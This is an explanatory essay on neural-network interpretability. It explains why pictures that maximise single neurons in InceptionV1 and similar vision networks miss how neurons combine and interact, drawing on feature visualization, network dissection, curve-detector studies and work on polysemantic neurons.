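# Why inspecting single neurons in a neural network's hidden layers misses the interactions between them

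## Hidden layers, activations and pictures of single neurons

Interpretability research tries to work out what a trained neural network computes and how. For networks that classify photographs, a common method is to make a picture for each neuron showing what activates it most strongly. For some neurons, a viewer can recognize the subject at a glance, such as a wheel, a palm tree or a dog's snout. But each stage of the network passes on the values of hundreds of neurons together, and what the next stage computes depends on their combination. Each picture can therefore be accurate while the collection still leaves out much of how the stage works.

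### From pixels to activation vectors

A convolutional network is a chain of layers. The first takes in the image as three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. The last outputs a probability for each class of object. The layers in between are called hidden layers.

InceptionV1, or GoogLeNet, is a convenient network for following an image through its layers. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues built it to sort photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 classes (*Going deeper with convolutions*, 2014). It takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels. The first layer slides 64 filters across the image, each covering a patch of 7 by 7 pixels. At each position, a filter multiplies the pixel values under it by its weights, adds up the products and a constant, and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative (this is called rectification). The filters move two pixels at a time, so each one produces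 a 112 by 112 grid of numbers.

Later layers repeat the operation on the grids from the layer before. A filter in the second layer covers a small patch of all 64 grids, so its output depends on a mixture of first-layer results. Occasional pooling layers shrink the grids by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. By the layer that Szegedy and colleagues labelled 4c, about halfway through, the grid has shrunk to 14 by 14 and the number of filters has grown to 512. InceptionV1 runs several filter sizes side by side, and the 512 come from four parallel branches of 128, 256, 64 and 64. At the end, the network averages each of its final 1,024 grids into a single number, then uses weighted sums of those numbers to score the classes.

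Each filter's output over the whole grid is a channel. It is simpler to count each channel as one neuron, because the filter's weights are the same at every position. Layer 4c then has 512 neurons, and each has 196 values per photograph, one for each position on the 14 × 14 grid. These values are the neuron's activations. Some researchers instead use "neuron" for one channel at one position, which would give layer 4c 14 × 14 × 512 = 100,352 neurons.

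*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), an article in the online journal Distill, describes a layer's output as a cube, with two axes for position in the image and a third for the channel. A slice of the cube at one channel contains one neuron's responses across the whole image. The column of numbers at a single position, one from every neuron in the layer, is called an activation vector. In layer 4c, one photograph gives 196 activation vectors of 512 numbers each. In a photograph of a dog on a beach, the vectors over the dog's ear and the sand come from the same 512 neurons but have different values.

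### Activation space

An activation vector can also be read as a point, with its 512 numbers as coordinates. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, defined activation space as the set of all possible combinations of neuron activations. For layer 4c, this space has 512 dimensions, one per neuron. Raising one neuron's value while holding the other 511 fixed moves the point along that neuron's axis. Rectification rules out negative values, so the layer's activation vectors all lie in the part of the space where every coordinate is zero or more.

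A neuron axis is the simplest kind of direction. In general a direction is any weighted combination of neurons, and to find how strongly an activation vector *h* points along a direction *v*, one multiplies each neuron's value by its weight and adds up the results:

h · v = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + h₅₁₂v₅₁₂

If *v* has a 1 in the 37th place and zeros everywhere else, the sum is the value of neuron 37. If *v* has several non-zero weights, the sum combines the values of several neurons.

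Suppose a layer has only three neurons, which respond to fur, wheels and grass, and at some position they take the values (3, 0, 1). The vector's value along the fur neuron's axis is 3. Along the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8), which we might call "fur on grass", its value is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. Both numbers are equally real, but the first is easier to look up because the network already has a neuron for it. Layer 4c has 512 axes that are easy to look up in this way and infinitely many other directions.

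### Making a picture of what excites a neuron

Training a network means showing it images and adjusting its weights. Feature visualization turns this round: the weights stay put and the image changes. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the idea under the name activation maximization and wrote it as an optimisation problem:

x* = arg max a(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

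Here *x* is an image, *a(x)* is the activation of the chosen neuron on that image, and *x\** is the image that maximizes that activation. The constraint holds the overall size of the pixel values at a fixed amount ρ. Without it, the procedure could increase the activation just by raising the contrast.

In a convolutional network, the program can maximise the neuron's value at a single position or across the whole grid. Olah and colleagues mostly maximised it across the grid. The program starts with an image of random noise, runs it through the network as far as the chosen layer and reads off the neuron's value. It then computes the gradient, which shows how fast that value would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. It adjusts all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the value, then repeats the process with the new image. Olah and colleagues ran 2,560 of these steps per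 picture.

This simple method doesn't work. The neuron's value climbs, but the image fills with fine speckle that resembles nothing in any photograph. Olah and colleagues linked the speckle to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. They attributed part of it to pooling and to filters that skip pixels, both of which create checkerboard patterns in the gradient, and said they did not fully understand the rest. Useful pictures require a regulariser, an extra pressure towards images that look natural. Most papers on feature visualization are largely about which regulariser to use.

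One effective regulariser is to keep moving the image. Before each step, Olah and colleagues shifted it by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5 per cent, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels, choosing the amounts at random. These movements disrupt a speckle pattern that depends on every pixel being in exactly the right place, but they leave a shape such as a wheel recognisable.

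Another approach reduces the speckle directly by controlling the image's frequencies. High frequencies are changes over very short distances, such as from one pixel to the next. Penalising differences between neighbouring pixels, or blurring the image slightly at every step, suppresses this noise, but it also suppresses real edges, which are abrupt changes too. Olah and colleagues preferred to change the coordinates in which the optimisation runs. They described the image as a sum of waves, from coarse to fine, rescaled the waves so that all frequencies carried equal energy, and removed the correlations between colours. The same images remain optimal, but the optimisation takes a different path towards them. They could not tell whether this only speeds up the search or also makes it end at a different image.

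The strongest regularisers search only among images that a second network, a generator trained on photographs, can produce. These give the most realistic results, but they make it hard to tell which parts of the picture come from the neuron and which from the generator. The other methods have a milder form of this problem, since each assumes something about what an image should look like.

### Showing real photographs instead

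An older and simpler way to find out what activates a neuron is to run a large set of photographs through the network, sort them by the neuron's activation, and look at the ones at the top. These are the neuron's top-activating dataset examples. They are real images, so their appearance doesn't depend on a choice of regulariser, and they tend to be varied. Images further down the ranking show what activates the neuron only moderately.

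The photographs that activate a neuron most strongly don't show which part of the image mattered. If they all contain a dog on a lawn, the neuron may respond to the dog, the lawn or the colour green. Erhan and colleagues raised this difficulty in 2009, along with the practical difficulties of deciding how many photographs to keep for each neuron and working out what those photographs have in common. An optimised image starts from noise, so it is less likely to include things that merely accompany the cause in photographs. But it usually shows a single extreme case, which can also mislead.

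A neuron in layer 4a of InceptionV1 (unit 143) shows how the two methods correct each other. Its optimised image has eyes and downward-curving edges, so a viewer would reasonably think the neuron detects the tops of dogs' heads. Olah and colleagues then optimised several images at once, with an added term that pushed them to differ. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upwards, but they all had the texture of fur. The dataset examples were broadly consistent with this, and included a photograph of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

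The same method gave a stranger result for unit 55 of layer 4e, which responds to cats, foxes and car bodies. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and a single picture of it would not show that it responds to such different things.

### Two much-studied networks

A large share of the work on pictures of neurons concerns just two old networks, AlexNet and InceptionV1. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) described AlexNet, which has five convolutional layers and 60 million parameters and won the ImageNet competition in 2012. The Computer History Museum credited it with starting today's prevailing approach to AI (*CHM Makes AlexNet Source Code Available to the Public*, 2025). InceptionV1 won the competition's classification task in 2014 with a twelfth of AlexNet's parameters, by its developers' count.

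Researchers studied these networks partly because they were famous, and soon also because they were convenient. In 2020 OpenAI released Microscope, a public library with a picture of every neuron in several vision networks. OpenAI compared these networks to model organisms in biology, the few species that many laboratories study so that they can compare results. Making such a set of pictures can take hundreds of hours of computing on graphics processors. Once it exists, anyone can look up a neuron by its number and check what others have claimed about it.

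*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* used InceptionV1 partly because its neurons seemed "unusually semantically meaningful", though the article did not explain why. Evidence from this network may therefore make inspecting neurons one at a time look more effective than it generally is, since other networks could well be harder to interpret.

### From single neurons to whole activations

Erhan and colleagues had good reason to be hopeful about single neurons. Their networks were tiny by later standards and were trained on handwritten digits and patches of natural photographs 12 pixels across. They ran the optimisation for each neuron from nine different noise images and nearly always got much the same pattern. They also fed each neuron's pattern back into the network to see whether it excited other neurons, and found that the patterns were mostly specific to one neuron. But with slightly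 larger patches, 20 pixels across, the different starts no longer converged on one pattern. Erhan and colleagues wrote that it was perhaps unrealistic to expect a simple picture for every neuron as images grew.

By 2017 researchers were also studying simple combinations of neurons. Olah and colleagues optimised an image for the sum of two neurons' activations, one for black-and-white images and one for mosaics, and got a black-and-white mosaic. But they had to choose the two neurons themselves, and they admitted to having "almost no clue" how to pick out meaningful directions in general.

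The following year, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* avoided this choice by taking the activation vectors that a given photograph produces at each position and displaying what each one contained. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) extended this from one photograph to a million, averaging similar activation vectors and laying the results out as a map. The article compares neurons to the letters of the alphabet, since a reader learns far more about what English can express from seeing how its 26 letters combine into words than from seeing the letters alone.

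### After 512 pictures

The online appendix to *Feature Visualization* has a picture for each of the 512 neurons in layer 4c, which it recommends as probably the most rewarding layer to start with. Some of these neurons respond to palm trees, houses or dogs on leashes, and a good many respond to wheels. Someone who looks through all 512 pictures can tell that the layer responds to recognisable things, whereas layer 3a responds to small textures. They can tentatively name many of the 512 axes, ideally after checking the dataset examples. For each axis, they have seen one image that makes the neuron's value very high.

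The viewer has not yet seen an activation vector. An ordinary photograph produces 196 of them in this layer, each with a value for every neuron, and the viewer's list of names doesn't show which neurons tend to be active together or what the next layer does when they are. OpenAI's announcement of Microscope gives the example of researchers wanting to claim that neuron 447 in layer 4c is a car detector built from a wheel detector and a window detector in layer 4b. Pictures of the three neurons are enough to suggest this, but whether it is true depends on how the wheel and window neurons act together on neuron 447, which separate pictures do not show.

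## What a set of one-neuron pictures cannot show

To make a picture of neuron 37 in layer 4c, the program changes an image until h₃₇ is as large as it can get. The other 511 values in the activation vector don't enter into the calculation. Each picture therefore probes a 512-dimensional space by pushing one coordinate to an extreme, while the others take whatever values the image produces.

Studying neurons this way has a precedent in neuroscience. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) describes experiments in which researchers tried various images and found that oriented edges made one particular brain cell respond strongly. An experimenter with a single electrode has to study one cell at a time, but a program that runs InceptionV1 computes all 512 values, and the usual procedure discards 511 of them.

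### The other 511 values

The picture shown for one neuron usually excites others too, since their activations are not controlled. An image's activation vector lies on neuron 37's axis only if every other neuron in the layer has zero activation. That is unlikely, because all 512 neurons compute their values from the same earlier layers. An image full of wheels, for example, will probably excite several wheel neurons, and perhaps others that respond to metal or curved edges.

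In *DORA*, Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022) measured this kind of overlap in the output layer of ResNet18, another ImageNet classifier, where each unit stands for one class. They divided a set of photographs into 100 blocks of 500. For the Siberian husky unit and others, they took the photograph from each block that most excited the unit, then averaged each unit's response to the photographs chosen for the others. The ratio between the husky and Alaskan malamute units' responses was nearly the same for both sets of photographs. For huskies and aircraft carriers, the two pairs of responses were perpendicular when treated as vectors, as they would be if each set excited only its own unit. The zebra and lionfish units also responded strongly to each other's photographs, because both animals have black and white stripes.

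Bykov and colleagues picked the comparisons with the husky by hand, and these are output units, so we can't estimate from the figures how common such overlap is in a hidden layer. But the figures do show that a set of top images labelled "zebra" can also serve as a set for "lionfish", and that no one would notice without checking the second unit's value.

The uncontrolled values may also be unlike any that a photograph produces. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested this in InceptionV1. They made optimised images for the units of the last layer, where the correct class for each unit is known, and ran those images back through the network. At every earlier layer they compared the activations with those of natural photographs, on a scale where 1 is the typical similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs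 of different classes. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the optimised images scored close to 0. In those layers, the activations for an optimised image of a cat class resembled those for cat photographs about as little as the activations for a pizza photograph do. The similarity rose only in the last third.

Geirhos and colleagues did not run this check on pictures of hidden neurons, which may do better because the optimisation passes through fewer layers. But the experiment shows how far the rest of the network's activations can drift while the optimisation increases a single value.

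It is possible to rein in the other values. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* describes an objective that rewards an activation vector *h* for pointing in the chosen direction *v* as well as for reaching far along it:

(h · v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)ⁿ

Here ‖h‖ is the length of *h*, the square root of the sum of its squared values, and *n* sets how much the angle counts. If *v* is the axis of neuron 37, any other neuron that becomes active makes *h* longer and lowers the score. The article uses this score to picture whole activation vectors. Applied to a single axis, it would give a picture that activates other neurons less, but possibly one of a state that no photograph comes close to producing.

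### What the highest values leave open

Much of a neuron's behaviour can't be inferred from its peak. Suppose a viewer has the images that drive a neuron to its lowest and highest values, knows those two values, and must predict the neuron's value on a new image. Guessing the midpoint is wrong by at most half the range. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, no rule can guarantee a smaller error, because for every neuron there is another possible neuron with the same extremes and very different values elsewhere. The viewer can't even be sure whether the new value is closer to the highest or the lowest. These limits hold even if the viewer knows that the function is piecewise affine (made of flat pieces joined at creases), as it is in networks with rectification.

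These theorems show that a neuron's picture alone is not enough to predict with certainty whether a photograph will excite the neuron. A photograph that closely resembles the picture may well still excite it most of the time.

With a whole layer there is a further gap, which would remain even if every picture were perfect. Call the activation vectors that some image actually produces the reachable activations, and write *R* for the set of them. The highest value obtainable along a direction *v* is

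M(v) = max h · v, over all h in R

A perfect picture of neuron 37 gives this maximum for one choice of *v*, the neuron's own axis, so the 512 pictures give 512 such maxima. Since no activation is negative, these maxima define a box that contains every reachable activation, but they don't show which parts of the box are empty. The examples below use invented numbers to show how much the pictures can miss.

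Suppose two neurons each take values from 0 to 1. In network A, images can produce any pair of values, so the reachable activations fill the unit square. In network B, any image that activates one neuron leaves the other at 0, so the reachable activations form only two edges of the square, (h₁, 0) and (0, h₂).

Maximising either neuron alone gives 1 in both networks, and even the activation vectors behind the pictures may match. In network B, the best image for neuron 1 must produce (1, 0). In network A, every point from (1, 0) to (1, 1) is equally good, so the optimisation may also stop at (1, 0). If it stopped at (1, 0.6) instead, a viewer who recorded both values would learn that the neurons can fire together, but the objective does not favour that outcome. Maximising the sum h₁ + h₂ distinguishes the networks, because the sum reaches 2 in network A, at (1, 1), and only 1 in network B.

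Researchers have also maximised pairs of neurons, of which layer 4c has 130,816, but pairs can miss interactions just as single neurons can. Suppose that three neurons are each either off (0) or on (1), and that images produce only four combinations: (0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Any two of the neurons show all four possible states, 00, 01, 10 and 11, as though nothing restricted them. Yet the three are never all on together, and none is ever on alone.

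| Reachable activations | Highest value of one neuron | Highest sum of a pair | Highest sum of all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight on/off combinations | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Only the four listed | 1 | 2 | 2 |

If the four combinations are equally common, the pairs also look statistically unrelated. Each neuron is on half the time, and knowing one neuron's value doesn't help predict another's, but knowing two determines the third. To find every restriction of this kind, someone would have to examine all 22,238,720 triples in layer 4c, then move on to groups of four.

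Maximising more combinations finds the outer edge of the reachable activations but not the gaps inside it. If the two neurons of network A took only the values 0 and 1, the reachable activations would be the four corners of the square. Every direction would still have the same maximum as for the full square, because a weighted sum over a square always reaches its maximum at a corner. Finding the gaps requires looking at the activations that real images produce.

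**A hundred neurons.** An activation vector may also lie a long way from every axis that has a picture. Take a vector in which 100 neurons have the value 1 and the other 412 have the value 0. Its length is √100 = 10. The cosine of its angle to the axis of any active neuron is that neuron's value divided by the length:

cos θ = 1/10, so θ ≈ 84°

The vector is almost perpendicular to each of the 100 axes that contribute to it and exactly perpendicular to the other 412, so none of the 512 pictures shows a direction close to it.

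The result depends on the neurons being equally active. If one of the 100 has the value 10 and the rest stay at 1, the angle to that neuron's axis falls to about 45 degrees, and its picture becomes a fair first guess at the vector's content. So the geometry alone doesn't show that one-neuron pictures fail on real photographs, because that depends on how evenly a layer spreads its activity. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* claims that networks rarely use neurons in isolation, but gives no figure for this.

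### Three meanings of "interaction"

Researchers who write that neurons interact may mean quite different things, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

They may mean *co-occurrence*, which is how often images produce each combination of values. Networks A and B differ in this respect. A full record of each neuron's value on every photograph, in the same order, would be enough to work out co-occurrence, because lining up two records shows when both neurons were active. Neither the pictures nor two separately sorted lists of top photographs contain that full record.

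They may mean *joint representation*, which is what a combination of neurons stands for. OpenAI meant this in its announcement *Introducing activation atlases*, which described a technique for visualising "what interactions between neurons can represent". For example, unit 55 of layer 4e responds to cats, foxes and car bodies, so a high value for it is ambiguous. If neurons for fur are active at the same position, the unit is probably responding to a cat or a fox, and if neurons for wheels are active nearby, it is probably responding to a car. No picture of unit 55, however good, can resolve the ambiguity, because doing so requires the values of other neurons.

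They may also mean a *non-additive effect*, where the next layer's response to two neurons together differs from the sum of its responses to each. This effect depends on the weights and rectification after the layer, and it can occur for combinations that no photograph produces. In network B, the next layer might respond strongly to (1, 1) without affecting any classification, because no photograph produces that combination.

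*Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) makes a similar distinction for directions that researchers learn from a network's activations. Two such directions overlap if they point partly the same way. The paper multiplies this overlap by how strongly each direction is active on each input, then averages over inputs. If the directions overlap heavily but are never active together, the average is zero, and the paper calls this "unrealized overlap". Neuron axes, by contrast, are always perpendicular, so their overlap is zero even for two neurons that are active on exactly the same photographs. Researchers therefore have to measure both how directions lie in activation space and how often they are active together.

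### Calculating a non-additive effect

Let g(h₁, h₂) be the response of some neuron in the next layer, with everything except h₁ and h₂ held fixed. Switching on neuron 1 alone changes the response by g(1,0) − g(0,0). Switching on neuron 2 alone changes it by g(0,1) − g(0,0). Switching on both changes it by g(1,1) − g(0,0). Subtracting the two separate changes from the joint change gives the interaction:

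I = g(1,1) − g(1,0) − g(0,1) + g(0,0)

If the effects simply add up, *I* is zero.

Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1), where ReLU (rectification) replaces negative values with 0 and each input is either 0 (off) or 1 (on). The sum is −1 with neither input on and 0 with one on, so the output is 0 in both cases. With both on, the output is 1. The interaction is therefore 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. Someone who switched on each input separately would see no effect and might conclude that neither input matters.

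The interaction in this example comes from the threshold, not from unusual weights. If the constant is 0 instead of −1, the four outputs are 0, 1, 1 and 2, so *I* = 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. Without the rectification, *I* is zero for any constant, because a weighted sum is additive.

*I* also depends on which input values are tested. If each input goes from 0 to 0.4 instead of from 0 to 1, their sum never passes the threshold, so all four outputs are zero and so is *I*. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) explains this with an identity that equates the interaction between two changes with the mixed curvature (how much one change alters the slope along the other) added up over the full range of both. For the ReLU neuron, all the curvature lies along the crease where h₁ + h₂ = 1, so a test that stays on one side of the crease measures no interaction.

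Experiments often start from the intact network and remove or replace neurons instead of switching them on. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) does this in language models, writing Δ(S) for the change that results from intervening on a set of neurons *S*:

I(i, j) = Δ({i, j}) − Δ({i}) − Δ({j})

The fourth term drops out because intervening on no neurons has no effect. The study takes 12 neurons at a time and measures all 4,096 subsets of them. Six of the 12 have the strongest measured effects on their own. The other six come from a ranking by estimated effect, so that the selection doesn't automatically exclude neurons that look weak alone. Measuring every subset of the neurons in layer 4c would take 2⁵¹² measurements, a 155-digit number.

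The interaction can be negative. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, built a toy network that computes a + b − a × b from two inputs. Each input alone gives 1, and so do both together, so *I* = 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. The second input adds nothing once the first is present. Removing one at a time from such a redundant pair makes both look unimportant. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) found the same pattern among larger components of the language model GPT-2 small, where removing eleven together lowered a performance score by 1.30, compared with the 0.67 predicted from their separate effects.

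The toy network also shows how a single neuron's influence can go undetected. Input *a* affects the output directly and through an intermediate neuron. For some inputs, the direct effect is negative, the indirect effect is positive, and the two cancel. Someone measuring only the total effect of *a* would conclude that it didn't matter, although it was active and affected the output along both routes.

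Liu and colleagues then found such cancellation in a small trained network that classifies handwritten digits. They chose a neuron that was very active on images of the digit 3 but contributed little to the network's score for "3". This could happen if its influence was weak on every route, or if strong influences on different routes cancelled out. They calculated the contributions of all 16,384 routes from the neuron through the next two layers and found large positive and negative totals, similar in size to those in cases where the neuron had a large net effect. They studied only one neuron, chosen because it showed this puzzling combination, so the result doesn't show how common cancellation is. But a picture of what excites that neuron would not have helped explain what it did.

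Some interactions appear only in groups of three or more. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) uses an output that is 1 when an odd number of its three inputs are on and 0 otherwise. Knowing two of the inputs doesn't help predict the output if the third is equally likely to be on or off. Pairwise scores have no separate term for a three-way effect, so the standard ones the paper examines include it in the numbers for pairs. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) measures interactions between directions found by a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild activation vectors from a few active elements of a large dictionary. It keeps or removes different subsets of these directions and fits the resulting behaviour with a sum of individual effects. The share of the variation left unexplained measures all interactions among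 two or more directions. Adding terms for pairs shows how much of that share pairs account for, and the rest comes from larger groups.

### Letters and words

The comparison of neurons with letters in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* invites an obvious objection. The 26 letters are enough to write every English word. In the same way, the 512 axes are enough to write every activation vector:

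h = h₁e₁ + h₂e₂ + … + h₅₁₂e₅₁₂

where e₁ is a step of length 1 along the axis of neuron 1, and so on. In mathematical terms the axes span the space. No activation vector lies outside their reach, so it may seem odd to call a set of pictures with one for every axis incomplete.

The axes provide a way to write down a vector once its 512 values are known, but they don't provide the values or show which ones occur together. In the same way, someone who knows only the alphabet can write 26⁵ = 11,881,376 five-letter strings but can't tell that "plant" is a word and "tnalp" isn't.

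One-neuron pictures also can't show what neurons represent jointly, because the image that most strongly activates two neurons together isn't an overlay of their separate images. The black-and-white mosaic in *Feature Visualization*, for instance, appears in neither neuron's own picture. Since pictures don't add up as coordinates do, mixing 512 of them in the right proportions won't give the picture for every vector.

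At InceptionV1's last hidden layer, knowing the neurons separately is enough to work out their effect on the output. After that layer, the network only averages and takes weighted sums, so each neuron's contribution to a class score is the same whatever the others do, and the contributions add up to the score. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* notes that this makes contributions fairly easy to work out there. Layer 4c is followed by several more layers of rectification and pooling, so adding up separate contributions gives only an approximation. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) calls an explanation complete if it accurately reflects what the network does. A list of axes can be a complete set of coordinates for a layer and still be far from a complete explanation in this sense.

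Comparing neurons to letters understates how much a single neuron can contribute. The letter "p" adds no meaning of its own to "plant", but a neuron that responds to wheels often does add wheels to the combinations it joins. Pictures of such neurons are more informative than an alphabet. The comparison also makes neurons seem simpler than they are, because a letter is either present or absent, while an activation can take any value over a range.

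Activation atlases have the reverse problem. A reader can see that a layer has a combination of neurons for sandy ground or for a row of windows, but not which neurons make it up. "Activation Atlas" also notes that a few hundred neurons can combine in too many ways to search, so an atlas shows only a sample of the combinations that photographs produce.

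## Whether the neuron is a good unit to read

Neurons are a convenient place to start studying a layer because they are limited in number and easy to look up. But the neuron axes could be an arbitrary choice of coordinates, like grid lines drawn on a map without regard to the roads. If so, reading neurons would be no better than reading directions picked at random.

### Why the neuron axes are special

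Whether the axes are arbitrary depends on what the network does to the activation vector. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words in a language model. Multiplying every embedding by a random invertible matrix *M*, and the weights applied to them by *M*⁻¹, would not change what the network computes, but it would change what every axis stands for. In such a space there is no reason to read one axis rather than any other direction.

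In layer 4c this trick fails because rectification acts on each neuron separately. Suppose two neurons have weighted sums of 1 and −1. Rectification turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the pair by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which rectification leaves unchanged, and rotating it back gives (1, −1) again. The results differ, so the effect of rectification depends on the directions it acts along, which are the neuron axes.

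Elhage and colleagues call the axes of such a layer a privileged basis. They argue that it encourages features to line up with neurons, where a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve or a dog's snout. One plausible benefit is that a neuron that detects wheels can output exactly zero when the evidence for wheels is weak. But the architecture only encourages this alignment, so we need experiments to find out whether the neurons of a particular network detect anything we can name.

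### Rotating the axes

Bau, Zhou and colleagues ran such an experiment in *Network Dissection* (2017). They assembled Broden, a collection of images in which people had marked, mostly pixel by pixel, where any of 1,197 concepts appear. The concepts include colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and whole scenes.

For each neuron, Bau and colleagues found the threshold that its value exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of positions. They enlarged the neuron's grid to the size of the image and marked the region *M* where the value passed the threshold. They then compared *M* with the region *L* that people had labelled with a given concept, adding up pixels over the whole collection:

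IoU = (pixels in both *M* and *L*) / (pixels in *M* or *L* or both)

IoU stands for intersection over union. A neuron counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score was above 0.04. This is a low bar. If *M* and *L* have 100 pixels each and share only 8, the score is 8/192, or about 0.042, and the neuron passes. Bau and colleagues found that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not how networks ranked.

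They also had human raters check the labels, using a version of AlexNet trained to recognise places. In its last convolutional layer, conv5, raters confirmed an earlier human description for 194 of the 256 neurons. For those neurons, the raters judged 71 per cent of the automatic labels accurate, compared with 91 per cent of the human ones. In the first layer, they judged only 37 per cent of the automatic labels accurate, because Broden has few labels for simple patterns.

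Bau and colleagues then randomly rotated conv5's activation space, so that each of the 256 new axes was a mixture of the old ones, and scored the new axes in the same way. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent. Partial rotations reduced it by less. The longer paper *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) reports a significant drop in both networks it tested.

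Rotation doesn't remove any information. If *f(x)* is the layer's activation vector, *g* is the rest of the network and *Q* is the rotation, the next layer can undo the rotation before it does anything else:

g(Qᵀ(Q f(x))) = g(f(x))

The rotated layer is therefore exactly as useful for classifying images, but much harder to read one axis at a time. This is strong evidence that the neurons of conv5 are not arbitrary coordinates. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) similarly reports that single neurons in language models predicted features of the text better than random combinations did.

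A random mixture of 256 neurons is a weak comparison, though, because a well-chosen combination of five neurons might match a concept better than any single neuron, and the rotation experiment didn't search for one. The score also depends on the labels, so a neuron that detects something Broden doesn't include will look uninterpretable. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) concludes that studying units one at a time gave insight into both a classifier and a network that generates images, but that the method relies on readable units emerging during training.

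### Ten neurons that detect curves

An IoU just above 0.04 does not establish what a neuron does. A group at OpenAI therefore studied a few neurons in much greater depth. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) claimed that a family of neurons in layer 3b of InceptionV1 detects curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each neuron at its own orientation. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) tested the ten neurons in this family, concentrating on neuron 379.

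The researchers first optimised images to activate the neurons, and always got curves, even when they added a term that rewarded differences between the images. For neuron 379, they then sampled photographs across its full range of values. Curves that matched the optimised image produced the highest values, and curves that were too flat or slightly turned produced weak ones. Curves turned by more than 45 degrees produced the most negative values before rectification. One of the researchers also sorted over 800 images by hand without seeing the neuron's values, and his categories separated cleanly by activation.

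Many of the photographs that most excite neuron 379 show clocks, so photographs alone would not rule out that it detects clocks. Cammarata and colleagues therefore drew curves from scratch, varying the orientation and radius. Some of these simple drawings raised the neuron's value to 24 standard deviations above its average. Changing the colour made little difference. Angles excited the neuron less than curves did, and its response grew as the corner became rounder.

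In a further test, the researchers worked out how the curve neurons compute their response, then built artificial ones by setting the weights by hand. *Curve Circuits* (2021) reports that the artificial neurons behaved approximately like the originals across a range of radii and orientations.

These tests are convincing together because they have different weaknesses. An optimised image may be unlike any photograph, a photograph contains things that merely accompany the cause, and a drawing leaves out the clutter of real scenes. The tests are therefore unlikely to all point wrongly to curves. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes similar tests with artificial images on a second family of neurons, which respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other. Different neurons in this family also respond to different orientations, and together they cover the full range.

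Some doubts remain even about neuron 379. It is active in only 11 per cent of cases, and usually weakly. Most of the images that Cammarata and colleagues would classify as curves seemed to leave it weakly active or inactive, which they attributed partly to labelling errors. When they weighted each activation level by its contribution to the neuron's average output, clear and imperfect curves together accounted for 55 per cent. Barely visible changes to a drawn curve could also shift the neuron's value by several standard deviations.

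The work took months, although the researchers had expected it to take a week. They didn't think every neuron required this much effort, and said they had understood the basics of the curve neurons at first glance.

### Random directions that look meaningful

An earlier experiment had suggested that single neurons were no more meaningful than random directions in a layer's activation space. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took images that a network had not seen in training and picked out the ones that activated a single neuron most. They then did the same for a random direction *v*, ranking the images by h · v. They tried this on a network for handwritten digits and on AlexNet.

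The top images looked related both for random directions and for single neurons. In the digit network, the top images for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left, and those for one neuron shared a diagonal stroke. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the whole activation space, rather than the individual neurons, contains most of the information about meaning.

They judged the rows by eye and gave no score, which makes this test much easier to pass than the one in *Network Dissection*. People are good at finding something in common among a handful of pictures. Bau and colleagues fixed their concepts in advance, so a direction could score well only if it matched one of them.

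Selecting the images with the highest values along a direction may also make random directions look interpretable. A random direction gives some neurons large positive weights, and an image can rank near the top because a few of those neurons are very active. If the same few are active in all the top images, those images will probably have something in common, even though most images with middling values for that direction share nothing obvious.

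*Feature Visualization* reconciles the two findings by reporting that random directions often seemed interpretable, but less often than neurons did. The rotation experiment is compatible with this, since its random axes still yielded about a fifth as many concepts as the neurons. Neurons are therefore a better place to start than random directions, but a layer also has meaningful directions that don't align with any single neuron.

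### Neurons with several unrelated meanings

The most direct evidence against reading neurons one at a time comes from polysemantic neurons such as unit 55 of layer 4e, which responds to cats, foxes and car bodies. Olah and colleagues argued that these don't share a subtle visual property, because the neuron's optimised images contained the eyes and whiskers of cats, furry legs and the shiny fronts of cars as separate things.

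Such neurons also make the connections between layers harder to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the single weight between them applies to all 25 pairs of meanings and can't be set separately for each.

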